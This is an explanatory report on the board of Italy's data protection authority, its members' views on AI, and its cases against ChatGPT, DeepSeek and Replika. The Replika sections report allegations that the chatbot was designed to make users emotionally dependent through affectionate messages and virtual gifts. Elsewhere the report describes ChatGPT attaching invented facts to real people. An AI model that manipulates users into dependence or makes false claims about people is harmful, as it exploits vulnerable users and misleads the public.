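# The board of Italy's data protection authority and its members' public views on AI

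## Who the board members are and what powers they hold

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's independent data protection authority. It was established under a privacy law of December 1996, and a 2018 decree made it responsible for supervising the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, in Italy, according to the Garante's *English section*. A Reuters explainer from early 2025 described it as intervening more often than its counterparts in many other EU countries. Its 2023 order against ChatGPT made Italy the first Western country to ban the chatbot temporarily.

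A four-member board, the Collegio, leads the Garante and adopts its decisions. Only three of the seats have been filled since January 2026. Members also discuss AI in speeches, hearings, newspaper columns and books, but a column by one member does not have the authority of an order by the board.

### How Parliament chooses the board

According to Parlamento italiano, the Italian Parliament's website, the Chamber of Deputies elects two members and the Senate elects the other two. Under the limited vote that both chambers use, each parliamentarian may vote for only one candidate, so the largest bloc cannot easily take both seats. Members serve seven years and cannot serve a second term. The four members elect a president and a vice-president from among themselves.

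The long single term is meant to keep the members independent of the government. The voting rule slightly weakens that independence, because a candidate needs the support of a party or group of parties to be elected. As a result, politicians routinely identify members by party, even though the board is meant to stand apart from politics.

The previous board's term ran out on 19 June 2019, but Parliament kept postponing the vote on the present board until 14 July 2020, as Panetta (2020) recalled in *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*. (Rocco Panetta is a privacy lawyer who once worked at the Garante; the IAPP is an international association of privacy professionals.) The Senate chose Pasquale Stanzione and Agostino Ghiglia, and the Chamber chose Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Guido Scorza, according to the IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members*. Blitz Quotidiano reported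 that they took office on 29 July 2020 and that day unanimously made Stanzione president and Cerrina Feroni vice-president. Their term ends on 29 July 2027.

### What the board can do

The Garante handles complaints, carries out audits and investigates whether companies and public bodies use personal data as the law requires. Where they don't, it can order specific changes, or restrict or ban the use of the data, according to the Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*. *The Italian Data Protection Authority* from the University of Padua's human rights centre, Centro Diritti Umani, also lists warnings and orders to correct or delete data, and notes that a restriction can be provisional or definitive.

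A provisional limitation is an urgent order to stop processing certain people's data during an investigation, before the board has reached a final view on whether the company broke the law. This matters for AI because a company whose chatbot cannot easily tell Italian users' data from everyone else's may have to suspend the service in Italy to comply.

Fines usually come later. Reuters lists €27.8 million for Telecom Italia in 2020 over telemarketing, €2.8 million for the bank UniCredit in 2024 over a data breach, and €15 million for OpenAI at the end of that year. The previous board had already issued large fines. Panetta counted three, for €11.5 million, €27.8 million and €18 million, in roughly the six months before his August 2020 note.

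The rest of the Garante's work is advising legislators and informing the public. Parliament and the government consult it before they pass laws that affect personal data, and it can also recommend new laws on its own initiative. It sends Parliament an annual report, gives evidence at hearings and runs campaigns to raise public awareness of risks. Legislators can ignore its advice, but the hearings and the annual report give the president in particular a regular platform, and much of what Stanzione has said about AI comes from them.

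### The data rules in one example

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a friend's email address. The rules do not apply to keeping that address for private use, as long as the person who has it does not pass it on systematically. The Garante's *Duties* gives the example of an address book.

Now suppose a bookshop gets the address and wants to use it for business. It has to tell the friend what it will do with the address, and it needs a legal basis, which is one of the grounds the GDPR accepts for processing personal data. If the friend has ordered a book, the contract is the legal basis for emailing her about the delivery. If she has ticked a box asking for the newsletter, her consent is the legal basis for sending it.

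The shop might also rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that needs no consent but requires the shop to weigh its own interest against the friend's rights. Keeping her address for a while to spot fraudulent orders would probably pass this test, but using it to build a profile of her reading and selling that to an insurer almost certainly would not. Most cases fall between these two. An AI developer that trains a model on text from the web is in a harder position than the bookshop, because it uses data about huge numbers of people who never bought anything from it and whom it has no practical way of asking for consent.

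Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company established in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. If the bookshop belongs to a chain run from Dublin, the Irish authority takes the lead and the Garante has to work largely through it. The Garante can act directly against a company with no establishment in the EU, because such a company has no lead authority. A company can therefore change how much say the board in Rome has by opening an office in Dublin.

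### The four members

The party labels below come from politicians and journalists, some of whom were in a dispute with the board. The labels indicate who backed a candidate in 2020, but are poor evidence of the candidate's views on AI.

Pasquale Stanzione, the president, is a professor of private law. He held a chair at the University of Salerno from 1980 to 2015, and his books include one on privacy law and one on minors and fundamental rights. Grenadine, a conference website, credits him with over 200 books and scientific works. *Report case, Schlein and Conte* (Gagliardi) reports that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has said he came from the centre-left Democratic Party's (PD) share of seats. He mostly speaks in formal settings, through the yearly address to Parliament, official statements and committee hearings. One hearing, in July 2026, concerned a draft decree adapting Italian law to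 the EU's AI Act, and his written text for it is *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (Stanzione, 2026).

Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, the vice-president, is full professor of European and comparative constitutional law at the University of Florence and a practising lawyer. She writes columns for several national newspapers and has often sat on government and parliamentary committees on constitutional questions, according to IAPP's *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*. Sigfrido Ranucci, a television journalist whose programme has investigated the board, has said that one of the four board members came from the right-wing League. He did not name the member in that remark, but it can only be her because the other three are accounted for.

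Agostino Ghiglia has the most political background of the board members. He is a former member of parliament who belonged to the right-wing National Alliance, and Ranucci describes him as the only member with roots in Fratelli d'Italia, Meloni's party. He has a law degree, worked as a journalist and directed magazines, radio and television. Until his election he ran businesses in fields including training, IT consultancy and cryptocurrency, according to 5G Italy's *Agostino Ghiglia*. He tends to give his views in press interviews, and by his own count he has written three books on digital education.

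Guido Scorza is a lawyer and journalist who teaches technology law, and the only one of the four whose career focused on the internet from early on. Istat's *Scheda relatore/moderatore* (2024), a speaker's note from a statistics conference, records that he co-founded the law firm E-Lex, advised Italy's innovation minister and sat on a policy subgroup of the Council of Europe's committee on regulating AI. The populist Five Star Movement (M5S) put his name forward. He has written for *La Repubblica*, *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, *Wired* and many other outlets, and publishes on his own website. Grenadine's *Guido Scorza* lists several books, including one with Alessandro Longo on how AI affects people's lives and freedoms. He has published far more comment on chatbots than the other three members.

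### Decisions, rapporteurs and opinions

The board issues orders and fines collectively. The Garante's staff, known as the Office, support the work, and one member, the rapporteur, presents the case to the others before they decide. The rapporteur will often know the case best and may have shaped the outcome, but having been rapporteur does not show that a member agreed with every part of the decision.

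Columns, interviews and books present a member's own views. Stanzione's speeches are less clear-cut because a president addressing Parliament speaks for the institution, but he has chosen to endorse the words, so it seems fair to treat them as his views too. It would be unfair to infer a member's opinion from a board decision alone, and because the four members come from four political camps, such inferences would often be wrong.

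### The Rome investigation and Scorza's resignation

In October 2025 the board came into open conflict with *Report*, the investigative programme that Ranucci presents on the public channel Rai 3. The Garante fined the programme €150,000 for airing a recording of a former minister. Ranucci told a press conference at the European Parliament that someone was "arming" the Garante to punish his programme, and that the authority seemed to be an offshoot of the government. Stanzione formally defended the authority's independence in the *Dichiarazione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025), treating the accusation as a matter of democratic balance. From early November *Report* broadcast a series of allegations about conflicts of interest, spending and closeness to politicians, including a visit by Ghiglia to Fratelli d'Italia's headquarters the day before the fine.

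The Garante's secretary general, Angelo Fanizza, asked the IT department to extract employees' emails and access records, apparently to find whoever was leaking documents. A staff assembly then unanimously demanded that the whole board resign, and Fanizza decided to step down that evening. The board said it had nothing to do with the request. Speaking for himself, Ghiglia added that the board had asked Fanizza to look into the leak, but only by lawful means, and would have stopped the request had it known, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025).

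The leaders of the PD and M5S called for the entire board to resign. Meloni replied that Parliament elects the Garante and the government has no power to remove it. Ghiglia refused to resign, arguing that politicians cannot demand an independent authority and also tell its members when to leave. His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint by the PD's leader, Elly Schlein, that the board had not been independent.

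On 15 January 2026 Italy's financial police searched the Garante's offices and seized phones and computers. Prima Pagina News (2026) reported that Rome prosecutors were investigating all four members for alleged embezzlement and corruption. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reports that part of the prosecutors' theory is that personal relationships with companies led to light penalties. It places a €44 million fine for Meta and a fine for the airline ITA Airways at the centre of the case. If true, the theory would bear directly on how the Garante treats technology firms, but it is so far only a hypothesis. The denials by the board and by Ghiglia date from November and answer *Report*'s allegations, not the criminal case.

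Scorza resigned within days and published his resignation letter on his website in Italian and English. He wrote that he was absolutely certain he bore no responsibility for what the prosecutors alleged, and he called the decision to resign right and necessary for the institution but unjust in substance. He argued that privacy is a fragile right, little known to the people who most need it and disliked by the powerful, and that even a credible authority cannot protect it unless the public sees that authority as credible. He admitted that until the day before, he had been saying he would stay.

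He repeated his view that both the journalistic and the judicial inquiries were useful and valuable to democracy. But in a mature democracy, he wrote, legitimate inquiries should not be able to cripple an independent authority before anyone has established who did what. He blamed this effect on sensational reporting, social media algorithms that amplify the most radical messages, politicians seeking easy attention, and the public.

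Leaving the board over unproven allegations is in some tension with the view that such allegations should not disable an authority, since leaving helps to disable it. Scorza answered, in effect, that the damage was already done and that vindication would take too long. He may be right, but his departure also left the board a member short.

The seat was one of the two that the Chamber fills. Stanzione told Parliament in his annual address on 2 July 2026 that filling it was urgent, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. Parliament does not appear to have filled it by early December. The Rome prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges or dropped the case either. The Court of Auditors, which polices public spending, has opened its own inquiry into the board's expenses, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026).

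Delays like this are normal in Italy. *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti* (Becchi, 2026) counts at least 13 late leadership renewals at nine independent authorities since 2014, with an average wait of more than eight months. The count includes the Garante's own thirteen-month wait in 2019–20 but not Scorza's seat, because it leaves out replacements for single members who resign. The three remaining members have less than eight months left to serve.

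## Scorza and the case for stopping ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI.

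Stanzione signed an urgent order on 30 March. *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* (Scudiero, 2023) explains that the Garante's rules let the president act alone in an emergency, but the order would lapse unless the full board confirmed it within a month. The order imposed a provisional limitation on OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy, on four grounds: OpenAI did not tell people that it was using their data, it had no adequate legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT's answers were sometimes false, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

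Scorza explained the order to the press, though he did not sign it. *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), a briefing published that week by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports three reasons he gave. First, OpenAI had collected data on billions of people to train its algorithm without telling them beforehand and, on the evidence the Garante had, without a proper legal basis. Second, it had not told ChatGPT's users why and how it used their data. Third, the chatbot's answers could contain inaccurate personal data. This list omits the lack of age checks, which the Garante described as pivotal. The first and third reasons also cover people who have never used ChatGPT, and Scorza's later comments on training data are mostly about these people.

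### Whether the order was a ban

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. The Garante maintained that it had forbidden only the processing of personal data until OpenAI complied with the GDPR, not the service itself. Social Europe defended the Garante on the same grounds, writing that the authority had given OpenAI weeks to explain itself and the company had decided to withdraw. Scudiero thought the order in effect required OpenAI to take the site offline in Italy.

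The Garante was right about the form of the order, but Scudiero made the stronger argument about its effect. A chatbot cannot answer an Italian user without processing her account details and whatever she types. Fortune (2023) pointed out that it was also unclear whether ChatGPT had to stop giving information about Italians to users outside Italy. OpenAI said that it believed it complied with the GDPR and that it worked to reduce the personal data in its training material.

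Because the order was a provisional limitation, the board could lift it as soon as OpenAI fixed the problem. Scorza expected this from the start. He described a plan for the Garante and OpenAI to examine the issues together, and announced a video call between them for 5 April.

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 11 April the full board, including Scorza, agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all four members as present. The table groups the conditions and gives OpenAI's response to each.

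| What the board required | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users and non-users how it trains on their data, and show users the notice when they sign up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to training on data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | Put up a web form |
| Correct false personal data in answers, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Offered deletion, and said it was still researching correction |
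| Stop using contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users opt out of training, if it chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Put up an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age, then plan proper age checks | 30 April and 31 May | Asked for dates of birth, and later chose an outside firm for the checks |
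| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without prior agreement |

ChatGPT came back on 28 April, about four weeks after it had gone, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The condition on legal basis narrowed OpenAI's options. OpenAI can rely on its contract with a user to process her data when answering her question, but training the next model is a different purpose.

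The campaign went badly. OpenAI pointed to an interview with Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, in *La Repubblica*, and to paid notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. In June it called the company's further plans for press and television below expectations and refused to lend its logo. The campaign was supposed to tell people who had never used ChatGPT about the form for objecting, since they were unlikely to visit OpenAI's website and find it themselves.

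### Training on data from the web

While the investigation was still open, Scorza spoke in a personal capacity at a conference run by Privacy Laws & Business, a data protection publisher. Its *Italy's Scorza* reports him as saying that data publicly available online is not to be used to train algorithms. As a fallback, he said that "at least data subjects must have an easy and effective way to opt-out." He admitted that this would be difficult in practice, but said regulators had to try.

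The first of these positions has a sound starting point, since the GDPR has no general exemption for data that anyone can read online. A woman who puts her phone number on a tennis club's website so that other members can arrange matches has not agreed to every other use of it. Taken literally, though, the position would rule out most of the text that developers use, because almost any large collection of web pages contains personal data.

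The fallback is much weaker, since it lets the developer begin and leaves each person to find out and object. An objection made after training mostly helps with the next model, because a developer has no simple way to remove one person's data from a finished one.

By October 2024 Scorza had moved towards the fallback, or was at least working within it. *AI's use of personal data highlights legal gap that needs filling* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports Scorza's view that legitimate interest is just the least imperfect legal basis open to AI developers in the EU. Developers cannot realistically rely on consent or a contract for data from the whole web, and legitimate interest at least comes with a right to object. But Scorza said regulators faced dilemmas in making opt-outs work and in upholding people's other rights, and concluded that legislators would have to fill the legal gap.

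Four days after Bertuzzi's article appeared, the board fined OpenAI, partly over the legal basis for its training. A critic could fairly ask how a company can break the law by failing to identify a legal basis when a member of the board thinks none of the available bases fits well.

The charge was narrower than that, however. The board found that OpenAI had not shown it had identified any legal basis before it started using the data. The impact assessment the company sent the Garante was dated May 2023, and its first draft was from 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Chiara (2025) records that OpenAI later carried out an assessment to support its reliance on legitimate interest. Even if the rule is a poor fit, a developer can still weigh its interests against people's rights before it trains a model. If that is what Scorza wanted, his two positions are consistent.

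The European Commission has since proposed new legitimate interest grounds for AI training as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, PPC Land (2026) reported in June. These would fill part of the gap Scorza described, but a clearer permission to train would move the law further from his view that web data is not for training at all.

### False statements about real people

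Scorza's third reason, inaccuracy, has turned out to be the hardest to act on. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A bank can do this easily by changing a wrong address in a customer's file. But a chatbot writes each answer by predicting likely words, so it can attach an invented job or crime to a real name without holding any file that contains the mistake.

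The board seems to have anticipated that correction might be impossible, because it allowed deletion in that case. Clifford Chance reports that OpenAI said it was technically impossible at the time to correct inaccuracies. Deletion helps someone who wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning her, but it does little for a politician or doctor who wants the chatbot to describe her correctly.

Other people complained about the same problem. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority about invented biographical details, and the privacy group noyb filed a complaint about accuracy in Austria in April 2024, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The board did not fine OpenAI for inaccuracy. The Garante referred what it regarded as continuing conduct to the Irish authority, probably including the accuracy charge, since ChatGPT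 kept making such mistakes.

### Criticism of the stop

Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister and leader of the League, called the block excessive. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), legal scholars who work on technology, raised the question of proportionality more carefully, along with the lack of European coordination and the protection of children.

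The proportionality argument against the stop is that the Garante could have set OpenAI deadlines and left the service running. Clifford Chance described the Garante's usual approach as "stop the processing first – investigate later". It said this might seem restrictive but thought it had proved an effective way to get companies talking.

OpenAI's record on the conditions suggests that losing the Italian market did more than the deadlines to make it comply. While it was still waiting to return to Italy, OpenAI reported that it had met every condition due by 30 April within 17 days. The television campaign was due after ChatGPT was back, and OpenAI never ran one that satisfied the Garante. One case cannot settle the matter, and a television campaign is more work than a web form. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, which is sceptical about European enforcement in general, also credits the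 stop with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

Italian users, including paying subscribers, lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. Scorza acknowledged at the conference that the decision had been unpopular with Italian consumers, but said the Garante would continue its investigation. This is a defensible reply from a regulator whose job is to protect people's rights, including those of people who don't use ChatGPT. But it doesn't show that the benefit to those people outweighed the loss to everyone else.

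The Garante said it did not want to hamper AI's development, AP reported in April 2023. Scorza made a broader argument at the conference, saying that privacy rights are becoming "commercial and technological assets" with an enormous impact on markets and geopolitics. If so, protecting them is partly economic policy, and rights and growth are not simply opposed. But a small developer without OpenAI's lawyers would probably find the April conditions much harder to meet.

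The complaint about coordination looked strong in 2023 but has weakened since. Any national authority could act against OpenAI on its own, and Scudiero hoped that they would find a common response instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023, but its report of May 2024 offered only preliminary views. By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and the Garante would still have been waiting if it had held out for a common European decision.

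### The fine and the Court of Rome

The board fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, with Cerrina Feroni as rapporteur, and announced the fine on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, show a legal basis for training, inform people properly, check users' ages and run the campaign. The board also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Cross-Border Data Forum article questioned the amount, which was close to the €20 million fine for Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass facial surveillance. It also said the findings themselves were hard to contest.

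OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, two months after Scorza left the board, the court annulled the decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide.

The court first considered the one-stop shop, which would make the Irish authority the lead regulator if OpenAI's only EU establishment was in Ireland. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already opened its sanctions case on 26 January 2024, and the court accepted that it was entitled to do so.

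The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an establishment in the middle of a case. The court therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is not binding but which it treated as authoritative guidance. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante did not adopt its decision until November 2024, so on this reading it should have sent the file to Dublin nine months earlier.

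The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones already over by February 2024. It relied on a passage in which the EDPB said the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also objected that if the power to act depended on whether a breach was finished, a judge would have to examine the breach to find out which authority could examine it, and one company could face several authorities over the same conduct.

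The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the breaches should apply. The court said that the law had not changed, only the fact that OpenAI now had an EU establishment. None of the exceptions, such as those for purely local cases and urgent provisional measures, helped the Garante's case. Other national authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court decided that the wrong authority had issued the fine, so it did not need to consider the other nine grounds, including the one on training. It never ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis, so the judgment supports neither OpenAI nor Scorza on that point. The court annulled only the November 2024 decision, not the 2023 stop.

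Lawyers disagree about what happens to the charges now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take them up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland. They fear that no authority can now punish the conduct.

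Their worry is most convincing for the data breach, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. It is less convincing for training, which OpenAI has continued to do and which the Irish authority can examine as a current practice. Christakis and Monga also say that the court dropped the distinction between finished and continuing violations without examining it. That is a little harsh, since the judgment gives several reasons for rejecting the distinction, but the judgment does not explain how the Irish authority gains power over conduct that had already ended.

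The day after the ruling, the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal because the court had not published its reasons. The court published them on 28 May, and an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, was still possible in June. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

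### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the board limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The board had used the same legal tool against OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI was negotiating within a week and back in Italy within a month. DeepSeek's companies, however, did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, and the limitation was still in force in March 2026.

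Scorza discussed both interventions in an episode of the podcast *Legal4Tech*. His reasons for stopping ChatGPT would apply equally to DeepSeek wherever the facts were the same, because none depends on a company's nationality. The companies' different responses are enough to explain why ChatGPT returned and DeepSeek did not.

The Rome judgment could still help DeepSeek. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel because it has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga describe a hypothetical case in which DeepSeek opens an office in one EU country and obtains recognition a month before one of those authorities issues a fine. On the court's reasoning, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid. Urgent stop orders are less vulnerable, because the GDPR lets a national authority take provisional measures even when another is the lead authority.

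## Scorza on chatbots that act as friends

Scorza's book *Diario di un chatbot sentimentale* (Diary of a Sentimental Chatbot) is about how chatbots affect people's lives. Luiss University Press published it in early 2025, while he was on the board. It covers chatbots from ELIZA, a 1960s program, to present models, according to *Videointerviste*, the video interviews page on his site, guidoscorza.it. He discussed the book with Vittorio Colomba in an interview called "Illusione di un chatbot amico" (The illusion of a chatbot friend). Scorza used that title on his site, though the host may have chosen the wording.

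ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, could imitate a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning statements into questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. It understood nothing, yet some people confided in it. *Interazione e relazione utente-chatbot* (Altobelli, 2025) calls this habit of attributing human qualities to machines the "Eliza effect". Weizenbaum became a critic of computing. In 1985 he called dependence on computers the latest and most extreme way people use technology to escape the burden of acting for themselves (quoted in Signorelli, 2024, *Chi era Joseph Weizenbaum, l'inventore del primo chatbot*).

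Some of ELIZA's users grew attached to it even though they knew they were typing to a computer, so regulators probably can't prevent attachment to chatbots by requiring a notice that says "this is a machine". ELIZA was a research project with nothing to sell. Companies now design companion chatbots to act as friends, partners or confidants. These chatbots can remember what users tell them, and the companies earn more if users keep coming back.

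Scorza also discussed digital education in his *Legal4Tech* episode, and the podcast's description calls regulation essential to guide technology towards human well-being. Education can teach a teenager that the chatbot has no feelings and that a company may keep what she writes. It is less likely to help once she is attached to the chatbot, so it cannot replace duties on the company.

There is little evidence yet on how chatbots affect teenagers. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Un chatbot per amico*, reports a survey by Samsung Electronics and the research firm Toluna in which 30% of Italian parents feared that chatbots could replace them in their relationship with their teenagers. The parents believed that 20% of teenagers already ask AI the questions they find too hard to ask an adult. These figures are a better measure of parents' worries than of what teenagers do. Sky TG24's *Chatbot e adolescenti,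 l'AI quanto può influenzare la crescita?* (2026) describes a study that lists the main open questions, and warns of a repeat of social media, which children were already using by the time research and rules arrived.

### The 2023 stop to Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot run by Luka, a company in San Francisco. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and Luka presents it as a way to calm anxiety, manage stress and look for love. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, Stanzione signed an urgent order provisionally limiting Luka's use of data about people in Italy. After seeing press reports and making its own preliminary checks, the Garante was concerned about the privacy notice, the legal basis for using the data, the lack of any age filter, and replies unsuitable for children and other vulnerable people.

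Luka blocked Replika in Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the order. It also offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to keep romantic ones for a paid version. On 22 June 2023 the board agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out. Luka had to:

- show users an updated privacy notice before they signed up;
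- put an age gate on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate refused could not immediately enter a different birth date;
- give people an easy way to object to the use of their data, or to see, correct or delete it;
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing the language of their chats;
- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

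Luka reported on 14 July that it had done all this, but Replika was still unavailable in Italy, more than five months after the stop. ChatGPT's absence had been far shorter.

### What the board found in 2025

The Garante's Office sent Luka formal charges in February 2024, and Luka never replied. The board decided the case on 10 April 2025 with all four members present and Scorza as rapporteur. It judged Luka's conduct as of 2 February 2023, the day of the stop.

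The board found that Luka had not identified the legal basis for each of its uses of data. The privacy notice mentioned the service, users' consent and whatever else Luka was "otherwise authorized to do" under data protection law. It gave no legal basis for using data to develop the language model. Luka later produced an impact assessment that relied on contract for the conversations and legitimate interest for developing the model, but the document was undated, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen these legal bases before the stop. It also lacked the balancing of interests that legitimate interest requires.

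The notice had other faults. It was only in English, did not state how long Luka kept the data, and was misleading about transfers to the United States. It told children under 13 not to submit data but did not state that the service was for adults only, so a 15-year-old who read it carefully could reasonably have concluded that she was allowed to use the service.

The third group of findings concerned age. Luka said that its mobile app had an age gate even before the stop. The board found no age check at sign-up or during use, since Replika asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika also did not block users who made clear that they were minors.

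The board treated this as a breach of data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs, because a service for adults does not need children's data. The Office had also charged Luka with lacking valid consent for children, but the board dropped that charge because Luka did not offer the service to children and so did not need a legal basis for serving them. This reasoning is logical but slightly odd, because it lets a company's own terms excuse it from one duty towards children it fails to keep out.

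In May 2025 a Garante press release, *AI*, announced a €5 million fine against Luka. The board also gave the company 30 days to correct Replika's notice and age checks. It did not impose a new ban on the service, although Frederick Bingham, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, described the decision as reaffirming the earlier ban.

### Declared age and verified age

An age gate that relies on self-declared age keeps out children who answer honestly or give up easily. Age verification needs evidence beyond the user's word, such as an identity document or confirmation from a third party that already knows their age. Some services instead estimate age from a person's face or writing style, which will wrongly admit some children and refuse some adults.

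Luka's age gate relied on users to declare their own age, with a 24-hour cooling-off period, and the Garante's technical checks showed that it was easy to bypass. A 15-year-old girl who was refused could open a private browsing window, enter a new email address, even a nonexistent one, and sign up as an adult. She could then correct the birth date in her profile and keep chatting. If she said outright that she was a minor, Replika asked her to confirm that she was an adult, but it did not react to less explicit signs.

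Many other services have the same weakness. Provinciali reports in *Too much data of minors* that a 2025 review of 900 websites and apps by privacy regulators found age checks that children could easily get around. Weak checks can still be worth improving. According to the Garante's *Press Room*, the authority restricted TikTok's use of data after a girl died in Palermo, and by May 2021, less than four months after the restriction, TikTok had removed more than 500,000 accounts of Italian children under 13.

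The board held that the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks did not excuse Luka, but it did not name a method that would be good enough. Luka could probably close the gaps the board listed by locking the birth date, strengthening the cooling-off period and analysing chats for signs of a child, but a teenager who lied once about their age and was careful afterwards might still get access.

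The decision also doesn't settle what the age limit should be, since the board was enforcing Luka's own limit of 18. In *Disegno di legge n. 1136* (2025), Italy's children's ombudsman, the Autorità garante per l'infanzia e l'adolescenza, describes a lively dispute between "prohibitionists" and "non-prohibitionists" over children's access to the web. The prohibitionists see an age limit with strict verification as the only remedy for the mental disorders they link to early use of social networks. The law has since moved somewhat in their direction. Orlando and Zampone (2026), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, list an EU Court of Justice ruling that member states may require pornographic sites to verify users' ages, and a British government plan to bar under-16s from social media.

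### Whether data law covers emotional dependence

Scorza's book is about people's relationships with chatbots. The board's decision deals with the conditions under which people confide in them, and it offers adults little help with the relationship itself. If Luka wrote a perfect privacy notice in Italian, chose a sound legal basis for each use of data and kept out every child, none of the board's findings would apply to Replika, even if it remained just as affectionate and as hard to leave.

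Bingham describes design features that make the relationship a problem. Replika appears to encourage quick bonding by bringing up love and affection, offering virtual gifts and sending frequent affectionate messages. In January 2025 three American groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Luka had deliberately designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent. They relied on consumer law against deceptive practices, which fits their still unproven allegations better than a rule about privacy notices does.

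The board considered emotional harm only when it assessed how serious the breaches were. It cited press reports of foreign court cases involving self-harm linked to the chatbot as a reason to treat the lack of age checks as serious.

It could have gone further under the GDPR in at least two ways. One was to apply the special protection for sensitive data, such as data on health and sex life, which a person is very likely to share with a chatbot acting as her therapist or partner. Luka argued that users give explicit consent by volunteering such details. This argument seems weak, because consent has to be informed, and Luka's notice left out much of what users needed to know. The February 2023 order listed a possible breach of this rule, but the Office left it out of the charges a year later, so the board never ruled on Luka's argument.

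The other was fairness. The GDPR requires companies to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and the board formally found breaches of lawfulness and transparency, but not of fairness. A regulator could argue that it is unfair to use a lonely man's confidences to keep him talking. To prove it, the Garante would need evidence of how the system uses his messages and what Luka optimises it for, which is much harder to get than a copy of the privacy notice. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but the Replika decision rests on the GDPR alone.

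### Objections to the Replika case

Some people may be better off with a companion chatbot. An isolated widower who sleeps better after an evening's conversation with one benefits from it, even if the friend is an illusion. Luka's own claims are poor evidence of such benefits, because the American complaint alleges that it invented testimonials and misrepresented research. The Garante did not measure the benefits either. It did not need to do so to decide whether the notice was lawful, but benefits matter when a regulator decides whether to suspend a service.

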